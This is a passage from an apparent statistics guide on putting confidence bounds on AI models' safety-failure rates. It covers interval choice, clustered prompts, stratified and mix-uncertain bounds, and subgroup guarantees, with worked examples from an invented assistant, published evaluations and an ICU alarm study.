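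The Wald interval's coverage was too low at all these sizes. Even with 100 questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the test results many times, also had poor coverage. The Wilson interval and a credible interval with a uniform prior did well, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice. Anglin's simulations, which used 10 to 250 texts, also found the Wald interval and the simplest bootstrap to be the least accurate methods.

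The simulation's set-up partly explains this result. The credible interval assumes that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and the simulation drew accuracies the same way. When the prior matches the simulation, average coverage has to be correct. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tested cases where models did better or worse than the prior assumed, and the credible intervals still generally covered at least as well as Wald intervals.

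The authors warn in their title against using the central limit theorem with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but they deny that any fixed number of questions is enough. They are right, because a few hundred trials are far too few when failures are rare. The 92.5% is an average over accuracies that mostly lie well away from 0% and 100%. In the sensitive stratum, where the true failure rate is 1%, the Wald interval does worse than that even with five times as many trials. The number of failures is a better guide than the number of trials, since almost any method works with 40 failures but the choice of method matters with 5.

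### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

Statisticians still disagree about whether coverage must reach 95% at every possible true rate or only on average. The Clopper-Pearson interval meets the stricter standard, but as a result its coverage exceeds 95% at nearly every rate. Coverage for the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals is above 95% at some rates and below it at others.

The case for average coverage is that guaranteeing coverage at every true failure rate wastes data. Suppose a developer sees no failures and wants to show, at one-sided 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This takes 2,995 trials by Clopper and Pearson's method, about 2,700 by Wilson's and about 1,920 by Jeffreys's. Compared with Jeffreys's method, Clopper and Pearson's uses about a third of its trials to protect against the least favourable true rate, which is a lot if experts must grade every trial.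 A team that tests hundreds of models with many different failure rates may care more about being right 95% of the time overall.

The argument for the guarantee is that a safety decision concerns one model, and its failure rate may be one at which the bound is too low more often than stated. With no failures in the everyday stratum, the one-sided Jeffreys bound is 0.19%. If the true rate is 0.2%, the developer has a 13.5% chance of seeing no failures and reporting a bound that is too low, although the stated risk was 5%. Averaging coverage over possible rates doesn't remove this problem, because the average depends on which rates the analyst includes. Bowyer and colleagues gave all accuracies equal weight, but a developer testing for rare failures expects rates close to zero, where the methods differ most.

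If the developer wants to show that a rate is below a limit, understating the rate is much worse than overstating it, so the Clopper-Pearson bound is worth the extra trials. Wilson's interval is a sensible default for describing a rate or comparing models, where a range that is too wide also misleads. The Wald interval's only advantage is that people can calculate it in their heads.

### When trials are not independent

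Every interval so far relies on 1,000 trials being 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. Tests of AI models often provide much less evidence than that, because testers run the same prompt several times, fill in the blanks of a template, translate one request into many languages, or set many agent tasks in the same software environment.

An extreme example is MSafeTemp, a data set for testing and training models in many languages. To build its test set, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 English requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, including harmless counterparts. They replaced the harmful phrases with blanks, translated the resulting templates, and filled the blanks in different ways. The variants add information, since one model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, complied with none of the original English requests but with 13.7% of the translated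 ones. But if none of the 200 original requests concerns forged prescriptions, the variants won't show how a model handles that topic.

Statisticians call a group of related trials a cluster. To see what clustering does to an interval, return to the case of m requests run k times each, where B is the variance between requests and V the variance within them. The variance of the observed failure rate was B/m + V/(m × k). This is the same as

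(B + V) / (m × k) × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ), where ρ = B / (B + V)

The first factor is the variance that m × k independent trials would have. The second is the design effect, which is how many times larger dependence makes the variance. Survey statisticians use the same formula for any clusters of k trials. The within-cluster correlation ρ is 0 if all requests are equally likely to make the model fail, and 1 if each request makes it fail either every time or never.

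The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect, and it tells us how many independent trials would give the same precision. For a single cluster of k trials, it is k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ, however large k is. Even if ρ were only 0.05 among all the variants of one MSafeTemp request, that family's effective sample size could not exceed 20, and the total for all 200 families could not exceed 4,000.

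### What 1,000 responses to 100 prompts are worth

Suppose the developer of the invented assistant runs 100 new adversarial prompts 10 times each. Of the 1,000 responses, 80 fail, which is again 8%. But all the failures come from 12 prompts. Four of these fail in all 10 runs, four fail in 6 runs, and four fail in 4 runs.

The ordinary formula gives a standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) = 0.86 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends replacing it with a clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences:

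SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/N²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, N is the total number of responses, s_ic is the result of response i in cluster c (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise), and s̄ is the overall failure rate. The triple sum covers every pair of different responses to the same prompt. A pair adds to the standard error if both responses fail or both pass.

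There is a quicker way to do almost the same calculation. For each prompt, subtract the number of failures expected at the average rate, here 0.8, from the actual number. Square the 100 differences, add them up, divide by N² and take the square root:

√( (4 × 9.2² + 4 × 5.2² + 4 × 3.2² + 88 × 0.8²) / 1,000² ) = 2.33 percentage points

This standard error is 2.7 times the ordinary one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 7.4, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.71. The 1,000 responses therefore carry about as much information as 135 independent trials. A Wilson interval for 80 failures in 1,000 trials would run from 6.5% to 9.8%. At the same 8% failure rate, the interval for 135 trials is 4.5% to 13.8%.

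Putting the effective sample size into an ordinary interval is a shortcut. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls it a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own failure probability drawn from a beta distribution. With few clusters, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small. Anglin found that accurate intervals for texts grouped by author needed both the effective sample size and a multiplier based on the number of authors. That multiplier is 1.98 for 100 clusters and 2.26 for 10.

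The developer could also resample whole prompts. A bootstrap over prompt families works as follows:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all 10 responses to each prompt drawn, and calculate the failure rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

In this example the interval would run from about 4% to 13%. If several prompts came from one template, the developer would have to resample templates instead. The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the responses within each cluster. In Anglin's simulations, it was more accurate when each author had written a moderate number of texts, but too conservative when each had written only a few.

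### How large the correction is in practice

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test where many questions concern the same passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10.

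Some data need no correction for clustering. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) studied people's preferences between pairs of models on the Arena platform, where users type their own prompts and rarely repeat one. Allowing for clustering by prompt barely changed the standard errors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), by contrast, language models rated each item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

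*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) provides a more typical case. It tested whether chatbots name a particular estate agent, car seller or insurance broker when a customer asks for one. Each of 120 prompts was sent to four models five times, giving 2,400 responses. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.258, the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90 and the effective sample size was 407. Żatuchin works for a company in this business and the subject is unrelated to safety, but the example shows that even a moderate correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when each prompt supplies 20 responses.

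Bowyer and colleagues later simulated tests with clustered questions and found that Miller's clustered standard errors still gave poor coverage when there were few questions. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage, but they had generated the data from that same model, which gave it an advantage.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied the problem on real results. One data set was GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school maths problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu measured how much a small maths model's score varied between draws of 100 problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of 10 templates. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed almost the same width, so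 their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

The within-template correlation was about 0.74, so adding more problems per template improves precision very little. Qiu calculates that with only 20 templates, going from 5 to 10 problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by about 2%.

Qiu also analysed SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair software from 12 code repositories. Tasks from the same repository share an environment, but the typical correlation was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories, instead of at random from the whole benchmark, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Trials that look closely related may be almost independent, so the developer has to measure the correlation.

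Estimating the correlation within clusters from the test itself doesn't work when there are few clusters. When Qiu resampled whole templates, coverage was 85% with 10 templates. When he resampled repositories, coverage was 53% with two repositories and zero with one, since a single repository contains no information about how much repositories differ. Correlations estimated from other data worked better, whether the data came from a pilot on different questions or from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect restored coverage to 93% to 98% on both benchmarks.

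This correction worked for the success rate of single attempts, but coverage remained as low as 76% for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. This matters in safety testing because an attacker can usually try more than once.

On MATH-500, a set of maths problems without templates, Qiu treated each combination of subject and difficulty as a cluster, and the design effect formula fitted well. But the variation came from drawing a different mix of subjects and levels each time, and it disappeared when he held the mix fixed. A developer who fixes the number of trials in each stratum should therefore calculate ρ within strata, because otherwise the difference between everyday and adversarial requests will be mistaken for dependence.

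### No failures in a clustered test

Suppose instead that the developer ran 100 everyday prompts 10 times each and saw no failures. The clustered and ordinary standard errors would both be zero, and every bootstrap sample would contain no failures. The developer also couldn't estimate the correlation from these data, because there would be no failures to check for clustering.

The developer can still get a safe bound by counting each prompt as one trial, which fails if any of its 10 responses fails. With no failures among 100 prompts, the zero-failure bound on the share of prompts that fail is 3.0%. A prompt's failure rate per response can't be higher than its chance of failing at least once in ten responses, so 3.0% is also an upper bound on the failure rate per response. The bound holds however correlated the responses to the same prompt are, as long as the prompts are independent. But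 it is ten times the 0.30% that the developer could claim from 1,000 different prompts with no failures.

### What repeated sampling can and cannot show

Running one prompt many times gives good evidence about that prompt. If the model doesn't fail in 3 runs, its failure rate on the prompt could still be as high as 63%, but if it doesn't fail in 100 runs, the upper bound drops to 3%.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied this idea to 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on risk categories from regulations and company policies. The prompts included five from each of 18 categories. Each of four models answered every prompt three times in a shallow test and 100 times in a deep test, both at temperature zero. Another language model graded the responses.

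In the shallow test, the open models GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had nearly equal safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the deep test, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. These rates include as failures incoherent answers and answers that avoid the request without explicitly refusing it. The rates of clearly harmful answers alone were 1.3% and 5.4%. For all four models, the share of prompts with no observed failures was lower in the deep test than in the shallow test.

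Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can greatly understate risk. This is true for individual prompts. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of passing every run in a test of 3 runs, but only a 37% chance in a test of 100. The share of prompts with no observed failures therefore falls as the number of runs grows, even though the model is the same.

But three runs of each of 90 prompts estimate the same average failure rate as 100 runs of the same prompts, only less precisely. Under the paper's scoring rule, the labels from Gemma's deep test correspond to a score of about 0.88, compared with 0.978 in the shallow test. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large with 270 responses. Something else probably differed between the two tests, perhaps the grading, so the comparison is weak evidence that more runs reveal a higher overall risk.

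More runs of the same prompts also can't show how the models would behave on other prompts. Each model gave 9,000 responses in the deep test, but if the within-prompt correlation were 0.7, these would provide only as much information as about 128 independent trials. Broadwater accounts for this correlation in his intervals across temperature settings by resampling whole prompts, and he warns that uncertainty estimates based on independence may be too optimistic. He also converts Gemma's rate into about 19,500 expected failures per 100,000 queries. That figure applies to a service whose users send only these 90 prompts, all equally often.

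Miller gives an example in which the questions' failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. He advises against lowering the temperature to get more consistent answers, unless the tester wants to study the model at that lower temperature. In the same example, a temperature of zero would make the model either always or never fail each question, which would triple the variance between questions.

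Repeated sampling also makes it easy to confuse the rate per prompt with the rate per response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per response, which matters more to users, could be anywhere from 0.24%, if one response to each of the four prompts was harmful, to 1.2%, if all five were.

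## Combining strata into a bound on the overall rate

The usual upper bound on a weighted rate is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, where 1.645 is the normal distribution's one-sided 95% multiplier. For the invented data set, with the standard error calculated from the observed rates, the bound is

0.17% + 1.645 × 0.042% = 0.24%

This bound is too low. The everyday stratum makes up 90% of use and has a zero-failure bound of 0.30%, so it alone could contribute 0.90 × 0.30% = 0.27% to the overall failure rate.

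The observed zero again causes the problem. If the true rates were 0.1%, 1% and 8%, the overall rate would be 0.26%. The formula's bound would fall below that true overall rate in about 25% of tests instead of 5%, almost always because the testers had seen no everyday failures.

### Adding the stratum bounds

The simplest repair is to bound each stratum separately, multiply each bound by its weight and add the results. However, if each of three bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be almost 15%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error between the strata, so each bound gets a third of 5%, or 1.67%. All three bounds then hold together with at least 95% confidence, and so does their weighted sum. With Clopper-Pearson bounds, the calculation is:

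- everyday: 0.90 × 0.41% = 0.37%
- sensitive: 0.09 × 2.45% = 0.22%
- adversarial: 0.01 × 10.99% = 0.11%

The total is 0.70%, about four times the estimate. The bound is valid but wide because it allows for bad luck in all three strata at once, which is much less likely than bad luck in one.

The waste grows with the number of strata. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) considers an idealised case with J equally weighted strata, where the sum of the stratum intervals is at least √J times as wide as a single interval for the overall rate. With 25 strata, it would be at least five times as wide, and matching the single interval's width would take at least 25 times as many trials. Hait still sees a use for the method because the stratum bounds all hold at once, so the developer can publish them separately or combine them with a new deployment mix after seeing the data.

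### Stratified Wilson intervals

In 2010, Yan and Su, in *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions*, proposed a less wasteful way to add up stratum intervals. They calculate a Wilson interval for each stratum with a multiplier smaller than usual, chosen so that the weighted sum has about the right confidence level. If v_h = p̂_h(1 − p̂_h)/n_h is the estimated variance in stratum h, the multiplier is

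z × √(Σ W_h² v_h) / Σ W_h √v_h

The numerator is the standard error of the overall estimate, and the denominator is what that standard error would be if the errors in all the strata were perfectly positively correlated. In the invented data set, the ratio is 0.80, so the one-sided multiplier falls from 1.645 to 1.319. The three Wilson upper limits are then 0.17%, 1.78% and 9.75%, and their weighted sum is 0.41%.

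This is much better than 0.24%, because a Wilson interval still has some width when a stratum has no failures. But the method is approximate, and it can't be used if no stratum has any failures, because the multiplier is then zero divided by zero.

Software can also change the target rate without warning. If the user supplies no weights, *R/prop_ci.R*, the code for these intervals in the R package cicalc, uses weights that make the interval short. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* uses weights based on sample sizes when it compares two groups. Neither set of weights is based on the deployment mix. Even with the right weights, the R function returns the raw pooled rate as its estimate. For the invented data set, it would report an estimate of 2.25% beside a two-sided interval from 0.11% to 0.50%.

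### Gamma intervals

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare death rates between places. They weight the rate in each age group by that group's share of a standard population, and some age groups have few deaths or none. Fay and Feuer (1997) developed an interval for this weighted rate in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*.

When failures are rare, their number in a stratum approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count. For a single Poisson count x, the exact upper bound on the expected count is the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean and variance both equal to x + 1. Adding 1 is like counting one extra failure, which keeps the bound above zero when x is zero.

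In a weighted rate, an extra failure matters more in some strata than in others. One failure in stratum h adds W_h/n_h to the estimate, which is 0.09 percentage points for an everyday failure, 0.018 for a sensitive one and 0.002 for an adversarial one. Fay and Feuer put the imaginary failure where it adds most. Writing w_max for the largest W_h/n_h, they use the gamma distribution with

mean: Σ (W_h/n_h) × x_h + w_max

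variance: Σ (W_h/n_h)² × x_h + w_max²

For the invented data set, the mean is 0.17% + 0.09% = 0.26% and the standard deviation is 0.099 percentage points. The 95th percentile, which is the upper bound, is 0.44%.

One of Fay and Feuer's examples closely resembles the everyday stratum. They considered the rate of Down's syndrome among children in Michigan who were their mother's fifth or later child, adjusted for the mother's age. The adjustment gave a very large weight to children of mothers under 20, but there were only 327 of them and none was affected. Even with 740 affected children overall, a single case among those 327 would have raised the adjusted rate from 75.5 to 110.2 per 100,000.

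Two other methods gave upper limits of about 84 per 100,000, while the gamma limit was 188. In a simulation based on these data, the upper limits from those two methods fell below the true rate 16% and 20% of the time, although the target was at most 2.5%. The gamma limit never fell below the true rate, so it was too conservative in this case.

Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, applied the gamma interval to weighted binomial counts like those in the invented test. They simulated surveys of a disease with an overall prevalence of 0.5%. When the weights were very uneven and the cases fell mainly in heavily weighted strata, two standard survey methods had coverage below 60%. The gamma interval kept at least 95% coverage throughout, but with very uneven weights it was often two or three times as wide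 as the other intervals.

Nobody has proved that the gamma interval always has at least 95% coverage. According to *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, it has had that coverage in every simulation so far, but narrower versions have not. One version spreads the imaginary failure evenly over the strata, which would lower the invented assistant's bound to 0.33%. Another uses a compromise between the distributions with and without the imaginary failure, which would give 0.39%. Both sometimes fell below 95% coverage on sparse county death records. The first would also fall below 95% here if the true everyday rate were 0.2%, because its bound would then be too low about 9% of the time.

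These formulas assume independent trials. Fay and Feuer suggest using a larger variance estimate when counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, as they do when trials are clustered. A stratum without failures has no estimated variance to enlarge, so the developer should set n_h to the number of prompts instead of responses there.

### Inverting a joint test

If the developer needs a proven guarantee, a joint test of all three rates gives a tighter bound than the Bonferroni sum. For every combination of stratum rates, the developer calculates the chance that the weighted estimate would be 0.17% or lower, and rules out the combination if that chance is below 5%. The bound is the highest overall rate among the remaining combinations. The guarantee holds because the developer has at most a 5% chance of ruling out the true combination.

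For the invented data set, a numerical search gives a bound of 0.48%. This bound comes from an everyday rate of 0.47%, a sensitive rate of zero and an adversarial rate of 6.4%. The testers saw five sensitive failures, so the sensitive rate cannot be zero, but a test based only on the weighted total cannot exclude that value. Hait credits Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024) with sharper tests that combine evidence from each stratum, for results that arrive one at a time. The search becomes harder as the number of strata grows.

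### Simulating from posteriors

A Bayesian analysis avoids the search. As with the Jeffreys interval, each stratum's posterior is a beta distribution. Its parameters are x + a and n − x + a, where a sets the prior. The developer draws one rate from each stratum's posterior, takes the weighted sum of these rates, and repeats this many thousands of times. The 95th percentile of the sums is the upper end of a one-sided credible interval.

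With uniform priors (a = 1), the result is 0.47%, and with Jeffreys priors (a = ½), it is 0.37%. As a approaches zero, the result falls to about 0.25%, which is again less than the everyday stratum alone could contribute. The prior matters this much because the everyday trials contain no failures, so the prior largely determines how quickly the probability declines at higher rates.

The effects of separate priors also add up when there are many strata. Suppose the developer had divided everyday requests into ten equally common topics, tested each 100 times, and still seen no failures. With a uniform prior for each topic, the posterior mean of the everyday contribution would rise from 0.09% to 0.88%, although the evidence is still 1,000 everyday trials without a failure. The estimate rises because each prior acts like one imaginary failure, so ten priors add ten imaginary failures to data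 that contain none. A prior that treats the topics as related would reduce this effect.

The table compares the methods on the invented data and on a version with no failures in any stratum.

| Method | Upper bound, invented data | Upper bound, no failures in any stratum | Does it have 95% coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.24% | 0% | No |
| Bonferroni sum | 0.70% | 0.45% | Yes, for any mix |
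| Stratified Wilson | 0.41% | undefined | Approximately |
| Gamma | 0.44% | 0.27% | In all simulations so far, but unproven |
| Joint test | 0.48% | 0.27% | Yes |
| Posterior, uniform priors | 0.47% | 0.29% | Depends on the true rates |
| Posterior, Jeffreys priors | 0.37% | 0.18% | Depends on the true rates |

The gamma bound is a good default for a safety claim because it takes one line of code and its errors have been conservative. The joint test adds little width here, and its guarantee is worth having if a release decision depends on the result.

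### When no stratum has a failure

The 0.27% in the third column has a simple derivation. If the true rates are p_h, the chance of seeing no failures anywhere is the product of (1 − p_h)^n_h over all strata. The joint test keeps every combination of rates for which this product is at least 5%. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

Σ n_h × (−ln(1 − p_h)) ≤ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

Since −ln(1 − p_h) is never less than p_h, it follows that Σ n_h × p_h is at most about 3. In other words, the expected total number of failures in the test cannot exceed 3. The overall rate is

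Σ W_h × p_h = Σ (W_h/n_h) × (n_h × p_h)

so each expected failure in stratum h contributes W_h/n_h to it. The overall rate is highest if all three expected failures fall in the stratum with the largest ratio. The joint bound is therefore about

3 × the largest W_h/n_h

With the invented sample sizes, the largest ratio is 0.90/1,000 = 0.0009, which gives a bound of 0.27%, the same as from the everyday stratum alone. The other two strata don't raise the bound, because an expected failure in either would contribute less to the overall rate than one in the everyday stratum. The gamma method gives the same bound, since only the imaginary failure is left in its formulas.

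The Bonferroni sum is higher, at 0.45%, because it allows each stratum about 4.1 expected failures, while the joint bound allows 3 across all strata. If the developer split the everyday stratum into ten topics as before, each topic's ratio would be 0.09/100, which is still 0.0009, so the joint bound would stay at 0.27%, but the Bonferroni sum over the 12 strata would rise to 4.9%.

A developer who expects no failures can also use the formula to plan a test. Proportional allocation makes all the ratios equal, which minimizes the largest one. Two thousand trials without a failure would then give a bound of 0.15%, compared with 0.19% under Neyman allocation, 0.27% under the original allocation, and 0.40% under equal allocation.

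### The pooled bound under proportional allocation

That 0.15% is 3/2,000, the zero-failure bound a developer would get by ignoring the strata. This needs justification, because the ordinary zero-failure bound assumes that every trial has the same chance of failing, but adversarial requests fail much more often than everyday ones.

The justification comes from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which holds that a weighted geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their weighted arithmetic mean. Under proportional allocation, n_h = n × W_h, so the chance of no failures is

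Π (1 − p_h)^(n × W_h) = [Π (1 − p_h)^W_h]^n

The bracket contains the weighted geometric mean of the success rates 1 − p_h. Their weighted arithmetic mean is Σ W_h × (1 − p_h) = 1 − p, where p is the overall failure rate. Therefore

chance of no failures ≤ (1 − p)^n

If p is above the pooled bound, the right-hand side is below 5%, and so is the true chance of a test without failures. The pooled bound stays valid no matter how much the rates differ between strata.

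For example, suppose there are 1,800 everyday, 180 sensitive and 20 adversarial trials, with true failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 8%. The chance of no failures is 0.51%. If each of the 2,000 trials had the overall failure rate of 0.26%, the chance would be 0.55%.

The argument holds only under proportional allocation. Suppose the test uses the original 1,000, 500 and 500 trials, the everyday rate is 0.2%, and the other two rates are zero. The overall rate is then 0.18%, but the test has a 13.5% chance of producing no failures, in which case a developer who reported the pooled bound of 0.15% would be wrong.

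When a proportional test does produce failures, every ratio W_h/n_h equals 1/n, and the gamma bound becomes the exact Poisson bound on the total count, divided by n. Five failures in 2,000 proportional trials would give a bound of 0.53%, whichever strata they came from. If the developer wants only one overall rate for a known mix, Hait recommends the even simpler design of drawing each request at random from that mix. Every trial then has the same chance of failing, so any interval for a single rate will work, though rare strata may get too few trials for their own bounds.

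### When the mix is uncertain

We have so far assumed weights of exactly 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A developer who knows nothing about the mix knows only that the overall rate lies between the lowest and highest stratum rates, because it is a weighted average of them. The observed stratum rates range from 0% to 8%. The 95% upper bound on the overall rate is 10.3%, the same as the adversarial stratum's bound, because every user could be an attacker.

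Usually the developer knows more than that. Suppose logged requests and past experience suggest these ranges:

- everyday: 85% to 95% of requests
- sensitive: 4% to 12%
- adversarial: 0.5% to 3%

Finding the highest overall rate allowed by these ranges is a linear program, meaning a search for the largest value of a weighted sum under linear limits. This one is small enough to solve by hand. Start each stratum at its minimum share, which uses 89.5% of requests. Then give the remaining 10.5% to the strata with the highest failure rates first. The adversarial share rises by 2.5 points to its maximum of 3%, and the sensitive share rises by 8 points to its maximum of 12%. Nothing is left for everyday requests, which stay at 85%. The highest estimate is

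0.85 × 0% + 0.12 × 1% + 0.03 × 8% = 0.36%

Assigning the remainder to the strata with the lowest failure rates first gives shares of 95%, 4.5% and 0.5%, and an estimate of 0.085%. Uncertainty about the mix therefore changes the estimate by a factor of four, before accounting for sampling error.

To include sampling error, the developer can calculate an upper bound at each corner of the permitted region, which is a mix where the limits reached determine every stratum's share. Corners are enough to check because, for any fixed set of stratum rates, the overall rate is highest at one of them. Of the five corners in the example, the mix of 85%, 12% and 3% has the largest gamma bound, 0.64%, compared with 0.44% for the original mix.

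Hait explains that calculating five bounds does not require another Bonferroni correction when the claim is only that the rate is below a limit for every permitted mix. One corner has the highest true rate, and the largest of the five bounds can be too low only if the bound at that corner is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. Using the Bonferroni stratum bounds instead would give 0.97%, though these would also cover mixes outside the ranges.

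The ranges may come from data. If 10 of 1,000 randomly logged requests were adversarial, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The developer then has to allow for the chance that the ranges are wrong, for example by allocating 1% of the permitted error to the ranges and 4% to the failure rates. Bayer and colleagues treat their survey weights as fixed and leave estimated weights to later work. In their example, a survey of coronavirus antibodies in the United States, allowing for error in the weights made little difference. This result comes from one survey of about 8,000 people, and the developer of a new product may have far less reliable information about its users.

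### When a change of mix reverses a comparison

The choice of mix can also decide which of two models has the lower failure rate. Suppose, ignoring sampling error, that models A and B have these true rates:

| | Everyday | Sensitive | Adversarial | Overall, original mix (90%, 9%, 1%) | Overall, riskiest permitted mix (85%, 12%, 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 0.26% | 0.45% |
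| Model B | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 0.29% | 0.35% |

Model A fails less often under the original mix, but Model B does under the riskier one. Model B's advantage on each adversarial request is 60 times Model A's advantage on each everyday request, so their overall failure rates are equal when there is one adversarial request for every 60 everyday ones. If 90% of requests are everyday ones, this happens at an adversarial share of 1.5%, which is well inside the developer's range. More trials would not settle which model is safer in use, because that depends on the mix of requests users send.

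A raw pooled rate would hide this. With 1,000, 500 and 500 trials in the three strata, we would expect Model A to fail 2.3% of the time and Model B 0.85%, which makes Model B look much safer for everyone.

A model with a lower failure rate than another in every stratum also has a lower overall rate under any mix the two share. If their mixes differ, the comparison can reverse, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose a successor to Model A lowers the three rates to 0.08%, 0.8% and 6%, but attracts more attackers, so that the mix becomes 88%, 9% and 3%. Its overall failure rate would be 0.32%, compared with 0.26% for Model A under the original mix. A developer who compares failure rates in use before and after a release should therefore apply the same weights to both models.

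## Judging many subgroups and the worst one

A small group can have a high failure rate even when the overall rate is low, because it contributes little to the average. If a group supplies a share w of all requests and the overall rate is at most U, the group's rate could be as high as U/w. The gamma bound on the invented assistant's overall rate was 0.44%. For a language that supplies 1% of requests, this bound rules out only failure rates above 44%.

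### A guarantee that held overall and failed in one group

In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) trained a neural network to silence false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care. The alarms warn of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm, but 71% of the 5,037 alarms in their data were false. Silencing a genuine alarm counts as a failure. The system could use a rule for silencing alarms only if the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of silenced alarms that were genuine was at most 5%.

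The overall failure rate on new alarms stayed below 5% in each of three training runs. But among the alarms without a usable pulse signal, about 6% of the total, the rate exceeded 5% in two of the three runs. In this group, 16 of 213 silenced alarms were genuine (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where every signal was present.

These counts overstate the evidence because they combine three runs tested on the same alarms. In the worst run, the 95% interval for the group was 3.8% to 18.1%. Still, the rate was higher without a pulse signal in all three runs. Syed and Yasaei point out that the guarantee worked as specified, since it applied only to the average over all silenced alarms, not to any one group.

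*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes averages dominated by frequent cases, averages that give every group equal weight, and the result for the worst group. For the three strata of the invented test, these are 0.17%, 3% and 8%. The right one depends on the target rate. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends reporting the worst group beside the average, and defining the groups before the test according to the decision at hand.

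A subgroup that cuts across strata needs its own weights. Suppose 200 of the invented test's requests were in Portuguese: 100 everyday, 50 sensitive and 50 adversarial. The model failed on five of them, all adversarial, so the raw failure rate for Portuguese is 2.5%. The failure rate on adversarial requests alone is 10%. If Portuguese speakers send the same mix of requests as everyone else, 1% of their requests are adversarial, and their weighted failure rate is 0.01 × 10% = 0.1%.

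### What dividing a test costs

After 300 trials without a failure, the zero-failure bound is 1.0%. If those trials came from ten groups of 30, the bound for each group is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. To make all ten bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, the developer can use the Bonferroni correction, which allows each bound a 0.5% chance of error. The bound for each group is then 1 − 0.005^(1/30), or 16%.

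Most of the increase comes from dividing the trials among the groups. With n trials spread evenly over G groups and no failures, the bound for one group is roughly 3 × G/n. For all the bounds to hold at once, the 3 becomes the natural logarithm of G/0.05, which is 5.3 for ten groups and 7.6 for a hundred. With ten groups, bringing every group's bound down to 1% would take 2,990 trials in total if each bound is considered separately and 5,280 if all ten must hold at once.

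Each training run silenced only about 71 alarms without a pulse signal, too few to reliably show a low failure rate. With 71 trials, the 95% upper bound falls below 5% only if there are no failures. A group with a true failure rate of 3%, about the same as for the other alarms, would have no failures only about 12% of the time. Syed and Yasaei conclude that certifying such small groups separately cannot be worthwhile. A hospital could instead never silence alarms that lack a pulse signal. It would lose little, because there are so few of them.

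The number of subgroups grows quickly when analysts combine attributes. Five attributes with four values each define 3,124 subgroups, if a subgroup can specify one or more of the attributes. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a software toolbox for testing medical imaging models, lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine. Ignoring combinations is also risky, because a model can perform well for each age group and each gender but poorly for young women.

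### Which claims need a correction

Whether the developer needs the 16% or the 9.5% depends on the claim. If the claim is a single number that no group's failure rate exceeds, the highest of the ten ordinary 95% bounds is enough. The group with the highest true rate can be above that number only if it is also above its own bound, which happens at most 5% of the time. So after a test with no failures in any group, the developer can say with 95% confidence that every group's rate is at most 9.5%.

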